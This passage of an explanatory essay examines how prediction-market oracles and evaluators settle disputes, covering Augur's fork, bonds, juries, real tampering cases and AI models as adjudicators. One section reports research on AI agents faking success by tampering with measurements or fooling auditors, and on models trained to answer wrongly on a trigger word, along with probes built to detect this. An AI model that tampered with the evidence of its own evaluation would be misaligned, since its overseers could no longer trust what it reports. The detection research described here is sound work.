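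| Step | New stake | Total on Yes | Total on No |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 10 on Yes | 10 | 0 |
| First dispute | 20 on No | 10 | 20 |
| Second dispute | 30 on Yes | 40 | 20 |
| Third dispute | 60 on No | 40 | 80 |
| Fourth dispute | 120 on Yes | 160 | 80 |

If the No side gives up here, the Yes side divides 80 REP among its stakers, who put up 160 REP in total. To continue, the No side would have to stake another 240 REP.

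### What a fork does

The game ends in a fork once a bond exceeds 2.5% of all REP. CoinMarketCap's *Augur price* gives the supply as 11 million REP, so the threshold is 275,000 REP. If the first stake is 10 REP, the sixteenth bond is the first to exceed the threshold. The limit of 20 rounds matches a first stake of 0.35 REP, which makes the twentieth bond just over 275,000 REP. At a week per round, a 20-round dispute would last more than four months.

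A fork splits Augur into "universes", one for each possible answer and one for "invalid". REP holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens to the universe whose answer they believe is true, and they cannot move them back. Anyone who staked on an answer during the dispute has to go to that answer's universe. The market settles on the answer whose universe receives the most REP, and all other unsettled markets wait until the fork is over.

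This penalizes lying differently from other token votes. Peterson and colleagues expect traders to avoid a universe whose token holders lied, so its tokens would earn no fees and lose their value, even if that universe had won. A UMA voter who joins a false majority collects a small reward, whereas the same voter on Augur would be left with worthless tokens.

The cost of an attack depends on how many honest holders take part. Let M be the number of tokens and S now the fraction that holders move to the true universe. An attacker has to move at least as many to a false one. If a token is worth P before the fork and P_f in the false universe, Augur is safe when

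I_a + I_p < (P − P_f) × S × M

Here I_a is the money held in unsettled Augur markets, and I_p is the money in outside bets that copy Augur's verdicts. If S is above one half, no attack can succeed, because too few tokens are left.

Peterson and colleagues assume that P_f is zero, that S is at least 20%, and that outside bets are at most half the size of Augur's own. The total value of REP must then be at least 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5 times the money in Augur's markets. But nobody can measure the outside bets. If they were five times the size of Augur's own, the multiple would be 30. When REP is worth too little, Augur raises its fees to discourage new bets and push up the token's price. It does this only once a week and by at most a third, so a sudden rush of bets can grow faster than the fees adjust.

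The most worrying assumption is that P_f is zero. Like the assumption that UMA's token would become worthless after an attack, it is weakest for ambiguous questions. After a dispute like the one over Zelenskyy's suit, traders might honestly disagree about which universe was true, and both tokens could keep some value.

### The fork of 2026

For years, nobody set off a fork. According to Crowdfund Insider, Augur's developers said before the launch of its second version in 2020 that no market in the first had come near the threshold. In October 2025, Omelchenko reported in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* that Micah Zoltu, who co-wrote the 2018 design, had collected 200,000 REP to force a fork. The plan was to imitate an attack and filter out holders who were not paying attention. Contributors would lose the REP they put in. Augur had no active markets at the time, which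 kept the disruption small.

The fork took place in 2026 over a market tied to NASA's Artemis II moon mission. Augur's *Phase 1* describes an eight-week escalation game between token holders and an attacker. Holders then had two months to move their tokens, according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*.

The fork now seems to be over. CoinGecko's *AUGUR REPV2_YES_1 Price* lists a token with a supply of 6.5 million, and the name suggests that it belongs to the universe where the answer was Yes. If so, more than half of the 11 million old tokens probably moved there. The exact share is uncertain because Augur also mints tokens as rewards. *Migratable objects in Augur*, a guide to the second version, puts the reward at 40% for people who staked on the forking market. According to Omelchenko, tokens that holders do not move within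 the 60 days stay in the old universe permanently.

More than half is far better than the 20% that Augur's designers had assumed, but holders had months of warning, including a notice on a major price-tracking site. The attack's backers expected to lose their money, and the platform had no active markets when they planned it. Those facts are hard to reconcile with a syndicated article from The Defiant that presents the fork as a test under real economic pressure. The episode is decent evidence that the software works and that holders respond when someone calls on them, but much weaker evidence of what would happen against an attacker with millions to gain.

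Augur is also small now. CoinGecko values all the new tokens at about $5 million, and they trade very thinly. By the designers' 7.5-to-1 rule, that would protect about $665,000 of bets, not much more than the $532,000 that one trader spent in Polymarket's Strategy market. A bond of 2.5% of the tokens, which could freeze every market for up to two months, would cost about $125,000, an amount a hostile competitor could afford. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* describes a successor proposed by Augur's developers, which re-mints and auctions tokens after a fork so that an attacker has to buy control twice.

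### Doubling the bond or the jury

Reality.eth, an oracle on the Ethereum blockchain, has a simpler rule. Anyone can replace the current answer by posting at least double the last bond, which restarts a timer. The answer becomes final when the timer runs out. If the first bond is $10, the minimum next bonds are $20, $40 and $80, and the seventeenth doubling brings the minimum above $1.3 million. Before the timer runs out, anyone can also pay to send the question to an arbitrator chosen when the question was set up.

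Without that request, the answer backed by the last bond becomes final. A false answer can therefore stand because nobody was watching, or because the people who knew it was false couldn't afford the next bond. A longer timer helps with both problems, but it also delays answers to questions that nobody disputes.

Kleros, an online court, adds jurors instead. It draws them at random from people who have staked its token, and a party that loses can appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one. A case that starts with 3 jurors goes to 7, then 15, then 31. If each juror costs $20, the fees rise from $60 for the first round to $620 for the fourth. A briber doesn't know in advance which jurors will be drawn, and has to win over a larger group after every appeal. But Kleros also rewards jurors for voting with the majority, so it has the same weakness as UMA's vote.

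Raising the bond required to continue a dispute discourages whichever side expects to lose from continuing. That side is the liar only if people expect the last adjudicator to get the answer right; otherwise, the honest side gives up.

### What Williams and Peterson proved

Williams and Peterson, who both worked on Augur's design, looked for conditions that make honesty the best strategy at that last stage. They object to votes that reward agreement with the majority, because a large enough group can lie without penalty. In their simplest oracle, a customer pays token holders a fee to answer a question, and the most popular answer wins. Before the next question, the customer removes from the pool all tokens whose owners lied or abstained, so those tokens earn no more fees.

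Their result rests on these premises:

- Everyone tries to maximize expected gain, is indifferent to risk and can raise whatever money a strategy requires.
- Nobody can stop a vote or a dispute from reaching the blockchain.
- The true answer is common knowledge when the customer asks the question.
- The customer removes the tokens of liars and abstainers, and no others.
- Lying costs more than it gains. They call this the economic soundness condition: I < ½ × (p − p′) × |T|.

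In the condition, I is the total amount the token holders together could gain from a false answer, including side bets. |T| is the number of tokens in the pool, p is the price of a token that stays in the pool, and p′ is the price of a token the customer has removed.

A false answer can win only if the owners of at least half the tokens lie or abstain, since otherwise the truth has a majority. Each of those tokens then loses p − p′ in value. A false answer therefore costs its supporters and abstainers at least half the number of tokens times p − p′. By the last premise, this exceeds the total gain, so the liars could not compensate everyone who lost even if they pooled their winnings. With a million tokens at $10 each, and removed tokens worth nothing, the oracle is safe as long as a lie gains less than $5 million. If removed tokens still sell for $4, the limit falls to $3 million.

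Williams and Peterson then add rounds of disputes and reason backwards from the final vote. If everybody expects that vote to be honest, disputing a false answer makes money and disputing a true one loses it. The customer therefore proposes the true answer at the start, nobody disputes it, and the vote never takes place. With several rounds, the proof also requires every holder to know that at least one holder has not backed a false answer.

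The rounds guard against sabotage by someone who wants to force votes rather than win them. If a single bond could force a vote, a small bond would make sabotage cheap and a large one would shut out honest users, so the required stake doubles each round. A rich saboteur could still stake on both sides and win back their own losing stake. Williams and Peterson therefore cap the winners' gain at 40% of their stake and destroy the rest of the losing stake, which in a long dispute costs the saboteur about 7% of everything staked.

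The last premise holds only if fees are high enough. Suppose the oracle answers n questions a year, with the same amount bet on each. Bettors pay a fraction x of their bets in fees, and investors expect a yearly return of Y on their tokens. The tokens are worth enough when x > 2Y/n. At a 30% return, fees must exceed 5% of bets if the oracle answers one question a month, and 60% if it answers one a year, so the design is a poor one for an oracle that people seldom use.

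The premise about the customer is weaker than it looks, because removing the liars' tokens earns the customer nothing on the question just answered. The only benefit is on later questions. On a single question, the customer would do equally well by removing the honest holders' tokens. Williams and Peterson concede this and leave open whether any mechanism could make punishing liars strictly better for the customer when the contract itself has no way to determine who lied.

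The common-knowledge premise rules out much of what agents do. Formally, everyone involved must know the answer, know that the others know it, and so on without end. The proof needs this because the penalty for lying depends on later customers seeing who lied. Suppose half the token holders report that 200 meals reached the shelter and half report that they did not. The next customer can't tell whose tokens to remove, so lying carries no particular penalty. If the shelter's manager posts a count online, anyone can confirm that the post exists, but that doesn't establish whether the food came.

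### Whether anyone will challenge

The proof also assumes that token holders already know the truth. In practice, somebody has to find it out and then risk money on it.

Take someone who has found a false answer. Let G be the gain from a successful dispute, B the bond at risk and q the chance of winning. Disputing pays when

q × G > (1 − q) × B

UMA's break-even chance is two thirds, because G is $375 and B is $750. Augur's fixed 50% gain gives the same break-even chance in every round, however large the bond. A 40% gain would raise it to 71%. Williams and Peterson considered replacing the rounds with a single huge bond and a 0.01% gain, but doubted that real people would tie up their money for so little. A challenger would also have to be more than 99.99% sure of winning.

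The decision to dispute an answer depends on q, the chance of winning, which can be much lower than the chance of being right. A volunteer who stood at the shelter door and saw no van knows the answer, but may put q at one half and keep quiet if the adjudicators will see only an invoice and a photo.

Finding false answers is a separate expense. If a check costs c, always reveals the truth and always leads to a successful dispute when the answer is false, it is profitable on average only when the share of false answers exceeds c / G, where G is the prize. For a $5 check and a $375 prize, that threshold is 1.3%. It rises to 1.9% if challengers lose one in ten of the disputes they should win, or to 5.3% if four people race to check each answer and only the fastest collects. If the check instead requires a $40 trip to the shelter, the threshold is almost 11%.

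When an oracle works well and nearly all its answers are true, checking them loses money, so people stop. Lying then becomes profitable and stays so until checks become common again. Someone who would gain $2,000 if a false answer is accepted and lose a $750 bond if caught can expect to profit unless the chance of being caught is above 73%.

Prediction markets partly escape this problem because anyone who has bet on the true answer will check it to protect their bet. A trader with $50,000 at stake doesn't need the $375 as an incentive. Few people have a comparable interest in the 200 meals. The shelter does, but it may not know that the agent has claimed a delivery, and it may not have $750 to post.

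### Planting errors on purpose

Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner designed in 2017, addresses this by deliberately introducing errors. Occasionally, a random draw hidden from the checkers requires the worker to submit a wrong result. The worker pays no penalty, and whoever catches the error wins a jackpot, so checking is profitable even if every worker is honest.

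If each check costs c and a fraction f of answers contains a planted error, the jackpot has to exceed c / f. With a $5 check and one planted error in 1,000 answers, the jackpot has to exceed $5,000. The average outlay is therefore at least $5 per answer, the same as hiring a checker every time. However, the jackpot provides some assurance that the checker does the work. A hired checker could skip the work and report no errors, and nobody would notice as long as the workers stayed honest.

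Planting errors is easy in computing because the worker can calculate the right answer first and then submit a wrong one. An evaluator could similarly add invented deliveries to the list that checkers receive, since it knows it never placed those orders. But the invented cases have to resemble real failures. If none of them has a card payment, checkers will learn to look for missing payments, catch all the fakes and still approve a real delivery where the van left with half the food inside.

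### Disputes that come down to one step

Disputes over computation have the further advantage that a referee can settle them by running a single step. Suppose two parties run the same program from the same input for a million steps and get different results. The referee asks each for the state of the program after step 500,000. If the two states match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Twenty such questions are enough to narrow the dispute to one step, because 2^20 is just over a million. The parties agree on the state before that step but not on the state after it, so the referee can run the step and see who is wrong.

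Some optimistic rollups rely on this procedure. A rollup processes transactions outside a blockchain such as Ethereum and posts the results to that blockchain, which accepts them unless somebody proves an error within a challenge window, often about a week. Because the referee can establish the truth with little computation, a liar gains nothing by having more money or votes, and one honest challenger is enough. Someone still has to check the results, so the checker's inequality applies here too.

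In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar scheme for AI models, called debate. Two models argue for different answers before a human judge, and each attacks the weakest point in the other's case until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. They supported the idea with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads one model's proof can settle problems whose solutions are quick to verify, such as sudoku puzzles. If two models argue perfectly, the same judge could in principle settle a class of problems thought to be far larger, which includes working out who wins certain board games.

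They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two competing players chose them. The players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not change them, so everything the judge saw was true, which nobody can guarantee for photos from a caterer.

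Debaters can't always narrow a disagreement about reasoning to one faulty step either. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which the dishonest side's argument had so many steps that the honest side couldn't say where the mistake was, even though it knew the conclusion was wrong.

The same halving can narrow a dispute over the meals. Both sides might agree that the caterer cooked 200 meals and that the van arrived at 5:40 on Friday, but the operator says all 200 went inside and a challenger says only 100 did. Further questions might reduce the dispute to whether one stack of boxes crossed the doorway at 5:46. A referee could rerun a disputed step in a computation but can't rerun a delivery, and so has to rely on any surviving records and the two sides' conflicting accounts.

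Narrowing the dispute still helps the referee work out which minute of camera footage to request, provided that somebody recorded it and the operator could not edit it. Footage would not have helped in the disputes over Zelenskyy's suit and Strategy's sale, because the two sides agreed on nearly all the facts and disagreed about the meaning of "suit" in one case and "sells" in the other.

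## Changing the reading or changing the event

Bonds, juries and votes are meant to make people judge the evidence honestly. They don't help if someone altered the evidence before the adjudicator saw it, or staged the event the evidence describes.

### Why honest adjudicators stop neither

The evaluator wants people at the shelter to eat. The event specified in the resolution rule is the handover of 200 meals by 6 pm, which normally indicates that people eat. The shelter manager's count is a reading of that event, and the adjudicator bases the verdict on that reading.

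Measurement tampering makes the reading show an event that did not happen. Event manipulation interferes earlier, with the event itself, which does happen but only because somebody wanted the resulting verdict.

| Case | Did the event happen? | Is the reading correct? | Did people eat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering: someone edits the count to 200 | No | No | No |
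| Manipulation: the van unloads 200 meals, then takes them away | Yes | Yes | No |

An adjudicator who sees only the count must treat a false count of 200 the same as a true one. In the third case, the adjudicator may know everything that happened and still have to approve the delivery, because it met the written terms. Bonds can protect the attacker, because if the rule names the count as the source, a challenger who knows the count is false will probably still lose the dispute and the bond.

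Whether an attack is tampering or event manipulation depends on what the rule specifies. In a market on the temperature at an airport, holding a hair dryer to the weather station is tampering, because the thermometer correctly measures the air around it but the rest of the air is no warmer. A trader who buys enough bitcoin to raise its price is manipulating the event in a market on that price, because the price has really risen.

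### A thermometer in Paris

In April 2026, Polymarket was settling its markets on the day's highest temperature in Paris with readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national weather service. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on April 15, setting the day's high both times. On April 15, it fell from a late-afternoon peak of 18.8°C to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. The markets for those two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than double the usual volume.

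One account staked $119 on the April 15 market and made $21,398 in profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Winning shares pay $1 each, so the trader bought about 21,500 shares for roughly half a cent each, a price that means other traders considered the outcome nearly impossible. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report a $14,000 win on the April 6 market.

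The evidence that somebody tampered with the station is strong. NPR cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other station in the area recorded the April 15 spike. Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a complaint based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and on the sensor data.

The evidence about who did it is much weaker. The winning bet was 20 times the account's usual size, and the trader deleted the account after meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause. Both facts are suspicious, but neither shows who was at the station. The hair dryer explanation is a guess from online forums. Météo-France said the investigation was still going on at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026).

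Météo-France inspected the station and took the case to the airport police. On April 19, Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but its markets still depended on a single station. Kalshi went further in August and now settles bets only after The Weather Company, a forecasting business, has compared the readings with nearby stations and weather models. That should catch a jump of 5°C at one station, but it may miss a change of half a degree, which is enough to change which bet wins when the true temperature is close to the line between two bets.

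The people who noticed the spikes had their own reasons to watch the station. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported them, runs a firm that certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport. Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, and some traders also raised the alarm.

### A map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes a daily map of the front lines in Ukraine. In November 2025, Polymarket used the map to settle a market on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports $1.3 million in bets and possible profits of up to 33,000%, which implies that some people paid about 0.3 cents a share. The map then showed Russia in control of a key intersection, the market paid out on a Russian capture,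 and the advance disappeared from the map. Ukraine was still fighting for the town days later.

Accounts of the timing differ. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on November 15. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) places the edit in the night of November 15–16, US Eastern time, but 10:48 UTC on November 15 was 5:48 am Eastern, at the end of the previous night. One of the dates may be wrong, since 10:48 UTC on November 16 would fit the institute's account.

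The institute confirmed that the edit was unauthorized and said it removed the edit before work began on November 16. That is enough to call the edit measurement tampering, whatever the motive. There is no proof that the editor did it for a bet, and the institute's statement doesn't mention betting. On November 18, the institute removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. One unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had been fired, but the institute did not confirm this.

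Traders also pointed to an October map that showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk shortly before another market settled. Two rival maps did not show this. The discrepancy is weak evidence, because mapmakers often disagree about a moving front and people who lose bets look for someone to blame.

The institute now puts a note on the map while its staff are editing and another when the day's version is final. These notes help a market only if its rule requires the final version. The institute also objected to any use of its maps for betting.

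Bettors sometimes pressure a source's author directly. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who claimed that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. A correction made under such pressure would also be tampering, even though every copy of the article would be authentic.

### Words on an earnings call

People can bet on which words a company's executives will say on an earnings call. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet about $84,000 on the October 2025 call of Coinbase, a US crypto exchange. At the end of the call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following one of these markets. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3" so that the words would count.

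No adjudicator could have objected, because any transcript would show that Armstrong said the words. But a market like this is meant to reveal what the company thinks is worth discussing, and his list showed only that he had seen the market. Armstrong said afterwards that he did it spontaneously, and there is no sign that he had bet. Somebody with money at stake could have done the same less openly, by working each word into an ordinary answer.

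### Five minutes of bitcoin

Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract pays $1 if the price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. Until August 2026, it settled on a single Chainlink price at each end of the window. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines whether traders buy the contract and then push the price of bitcoin itself.

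A small push to the bitcoin price can often turn a fall into a rise, because the median change over five minutes was about 0.07%, or $60 on a price of $90,000. A manipulator only has to tip the price at the last moment, so the push can be less expensive than it first looks from the trading volumes. In the median window, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange.

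Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading in the 100 days before Polymarket listed any contracts of this type with trading in the 56 days after the five-minute contract launched on February 12, 2026. After the launch, the imbalance between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. About a tenth of the price movement in those seconds reversed in the next ten seconds, whereas real news would usually have moved the price for longer.

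The pattern was strongest when a push could most affect the outcome. In about 6% of windows, the contract was trading between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. In those windows, the last-second imbalance grew 3.9 times as much as in the others, and a quarter of the price movement reversed.

They then labeled the 10% of windows with the most lopsided final trading as manipulated. The table shows how often the less likely side won when that trading favored it.

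| Favorite's price ten seconds before the end | Underdog won, ordinary windows | Underdog won, large push in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 90–100 cents | 1% | 34% |

The table shows that late trading on this scale can change the result, but it is weaker evidence of intent. Any large purchase raises the price, whatever the buyer's reason, and the ordinary windows include those where late trading went in the opposite direction.

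The estimate of who profited needs similar care. Dai and colleagues classify a wallet as a manipulator if it took part in at least five manipulated windows and made a total of at least $2,000 from them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. They gained $8.2 million in those windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The 821 wallets broke even the rest of the time, which is consistent with manipulation but also with luck, because lucky traders picked for their winnings in some windows would be expected to have average results in the others.

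An innocent explanation is that professional traders who had sold the contract were buying bitcoin to cover their risk. Dai and colleagues reply that a hedger would have built up the position gradually. There is also almost nothing to hedge once one side is nearly certain to win, yet half of the large pushes in those windows went against the favorite.

The best evidence came from a change in Polymarket's rules. Dai and colleagues propose either a longer window or an average price at settlement. Polymarket began using an average on August 7, weeks after Bloomberg reported their findings, and from August 14 it averaged over 60 seconds. With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. The burst of trading largely disappeared, and large pushes against the favorite no longer won more often than usual.

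Profits also fell. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets met the definition of a manipulator and made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. They made $8,000 in the 79 days after. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because past winners seldom repeat their luck. The disappearance of the burst is therefore better evidence of the change's effect. Even before the change, the burst was much weaker in the 15-minute contract, at about 7% instead of 50%.

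### Detecting tampering from what a model knows

An AI agent under evaluation could tamper with several readings at once, in ways its evaluator doesn't understand. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmarks for catching this. The paper's idea is that a model that can predict the readings may also have to represent internally whether they are genuine.

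Each benchmark has two sets of cases. In the trusted set, people understand what happened well enough to know that every measurement is correct. In the untrusted set, all the measurements may show success even though the outcome failed, and the detector has no labels identifying those cases. For the meals, the trusted set might be the deliveries that the evaluator watched in person, and the untrusted set might be all the others.

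The simplest benchmark consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one case, the program adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code behind the other two measurements. A robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still pass.

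The other three benchmarks use different material:

- **Generated stories:** an AI has to make a certain profit, and an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to fool the auditor.
- **Text properties:** a rewritten text shows the expected features, but for the wrong reason.
- **Function correctness:** a program passes every listed test but is wrong.

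Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to separate real successes from fake ones. One probe learned to recognize failed tampering. If two measurements show a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody may have tried to fake all three and missed one. The researchers applied this probe to cases where all the measurements agreed.

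The score was again AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector rates a random real success above a random fake one. Roger and colleagues used a model trained on the true answers as a ceiling.

| Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | The probe for failed tampering did best, but was far below the ceiling |
| Text properties | The same probe beat the baselines, but was not close to the ceiling |
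| Function correctness | No technique came close to the ceiling, and simple baselines did better than the probes |

The last benchmark is closest to a practical problem, and the techniques did worst on it. One likely reason is that the model was poor at predicting which tests a program would pass, so its activations may have held little information for a probe to find. The models were also small by today's standards, with at most 7 billion parameters. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the results don't show how well the probes would work against a model trying to avoid detection.

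Another weakness of learning from failed attempts is that they become rarer as the agent gets better at tampering. Suppose an agent tries to fake three records of a delivery and succeeds with each one 90% of the time, independently. The records will disagree in 27% of its attempts, which gives a detector plenty to learn from. If the agent succeeds with each one 99% of the time, the records will disagree in only 3% of attempts.

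The diamond example comes from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In their story, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while the people watching the screen do not.

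A second system trained to answer questions using the AI's knowledge could learn to report either what the AI knows or what a person watching the screen would believe. Both methods give the same answers in every case that people can label correctly, so training on those cases can't determine which one the system learns. Detecting tampering is a narrower task, because the detector only has to determine whether the measurements mean what they usually mean.

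Later work has had more success in an easier setting. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Probes could often read the right answer from a model's internal activity while the model gave the wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the accuracy lost to the errors, measured by AUROC, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging, but these models had been trained to give wrong answers on cue. An agent that learns to tamper because tampering is rewarded might represent the truth in a form that is harder for probes to read.

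### Defenses at the source

Taking the median of readings from three weather stations would have removed the Paris spikes, because an attacker would have had to tamper with two stations on the same evening to shift the median. This works only if the stations fail independently.

Adding sources protects much less against manipulation of the event than against manipulation of the reading. Chainlink already combined prices from many exchanges, but when someone pushed the price on Binance, other traders quickly moved prices on the remaining exchanges to match, so all the sources correctly reported a manipulated price.

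A daily high is easy to attack because one brief spike sets it. An average over an hour would dilute the spike. The bitcoin contract shows that averaging can also protect against manipulation of the event itself, at least when sustaining the manipulation is expensive. Averaging can't be applied to a word that someone says once. For the meals, the nearest equivalent is a second count at 7 pm, which would reveal that the food was missing after the driver took it away at 6:15.

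**Delayed finality.** The false advance in Myrnohrad was gone from the map by morning, so a market that waited for the final version would have settled correctly. Polymarket's usual two-hour challenge window can close while a false reading is still up. Waiting helps only if somebody reviews the source in the meantime, and it keeps everyone's money tied up. A delay would not have helped in the Coinbase market, because Armstrong's words stayed on the record.

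**A secret choice of source.** A market could pick one of ten weather stations at random after the day ends. An attacker who tampers with one of them would then succeed 10% of the time, but a long-shot bet can still be profitable at those odds. The Paris trader's $119 would have returned about $2,150 on average, and the market would need about 180 stations to bring that average down to the stake. The attacker also faces the cost of tampering and the risk of arrest, which may deter people more than the odds do.

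Keeping the choice secret works better for evaluators than for markets, because traders want to know exactly what they are betting on, while an agent only needs to know the task.

US exchanges must refuse to list contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, a legal standard that the regulator's staff restated in March 2026. Dai and colleagues argue that bets on short-term prices raise the concern behind this rule.

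The rule applies at the right stage, before anyone has money on the answer, but it has worked less well in practice. It already applied to Kalshi when traders there bet on Armstrong's words, and the Paris bets were on Polymarket's offshore exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated. Other countries can restrict access instead. In July 2026, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, as Mamudi (2026) reports in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*.

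An evaluator can apply the same test to a rule for an agent by comparing the costs of faking success and doing the job. If the rule accepts a photo of 200 boxes, the agent can satisfy it for almost nothing. If it requires a count at the door, somebody has to cook 200 meals and drive them there, though the caterer can still take them back and sell them elsewhere. If the rule also requires a count while people are eating, cheating saves very little.

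## AI models as adjudicators

Token votes take days, and phoning someone about every $10 order costs too much. A language model can read the rule and the evidence in seconds. According to Kota, a verdict from UMA's experimental AI bot costs about half a cent. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert who used AI help but checked its output carefully needed 13 minutes a question.

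A model also owns no UMA tokens and has no bet on the answer. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, stresses this advantage in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay for the investment firm a16z crypto. Conflicts of interest can remain, since whoever picks the model and writes its instructions may care about the result.

### Deciding and forecasting

An adjudicator has to work out from the available evidence whether, under a particular rule, something has already happened. Kota compares this to fact-checking. A forecaster instead gives a probability, and does well if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

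A model can get the second job wrong by treating it like the first. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 had passed 6,699.99 by January 1, 2026. It had, but all ten sources the search found were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. Three models took the lack of any report as a sign that it hadn't happened. The best answer from that evidence was "unknown", but the models had to choose yes or no.

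UMA's bot compares answers with the market price (UMA, 2025). This can catch obvious mistakes, but it makes the verdict depend partly on the bets it is supposed to settle. When a voter's announcement drove up the price of Yes in the Trump–Xi market, a price check would have supported the wrong answer.

### Agreement with UMA

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether models with web access could reproduce the decisions of UMA's voters on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had reached a final answer. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

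| Model | Agreed with UMA | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

Wen and colleagues treat UMA's answer as the truth, but UMA's voters can be wrong, and some have bets on the outcome. If they were wrong in 5% of these markets, DeepSeek's real accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether it repeated their mistakes or avoided them. To narrow that range, somebody would have to investigate the 27 markets where DeepSeek and UMA disagreed.

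The disputed markets may also have been easier to judge than they sound. UMA estimates that most disputes are about timing, and in those cases the final answer may be obvious. The models could also have come across UMA's decision. The only safeguard Wen and colleagues describe is an instruction to use information from before it.

Four models then received the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in a dispute, and had to identify the disputed ones. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 57%, while GPT-4o scored 40%. GPT-4o's score is too low to be bad luck, and reversing all its answers would have scored 60%, higher than any model in the test. The rules therefore probably contain some clue that GPT-4o misread. Even so, none of the models could reliably predict which questions would need a human adjudicator.

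### Three models, one set of evidence

Kota compared models' answers with Kalshi's official outcomes on 1,189 questions that closed in May 2025 or later. These outcomes are also one company's rulings, but they don't come from voters who have bets on the result. A search tool found up to ten sources for each question, and GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 all read the same sources. Always answering "no" would have scored 59%.

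| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read each other's reasoning | 76.11% |

Kota attributes the drop in the last row to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the counts don't support this. After reading each other's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't explain a fall of seven percentage points. The models must have been doing about as badly before they saw each other's reasoning, perhaps because their instructions were different. The result is weak evidence against debate as a way to settle disputes.

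The models were small or old by late-2026 standards. It isn't clear which OpenAI model took part, because Kota's tables list GPT-4o where the text refers to GPT-5 Nano.

### Why extra judges add little

If three models were each right 82% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. Kota's vote fell well short of that because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

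A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

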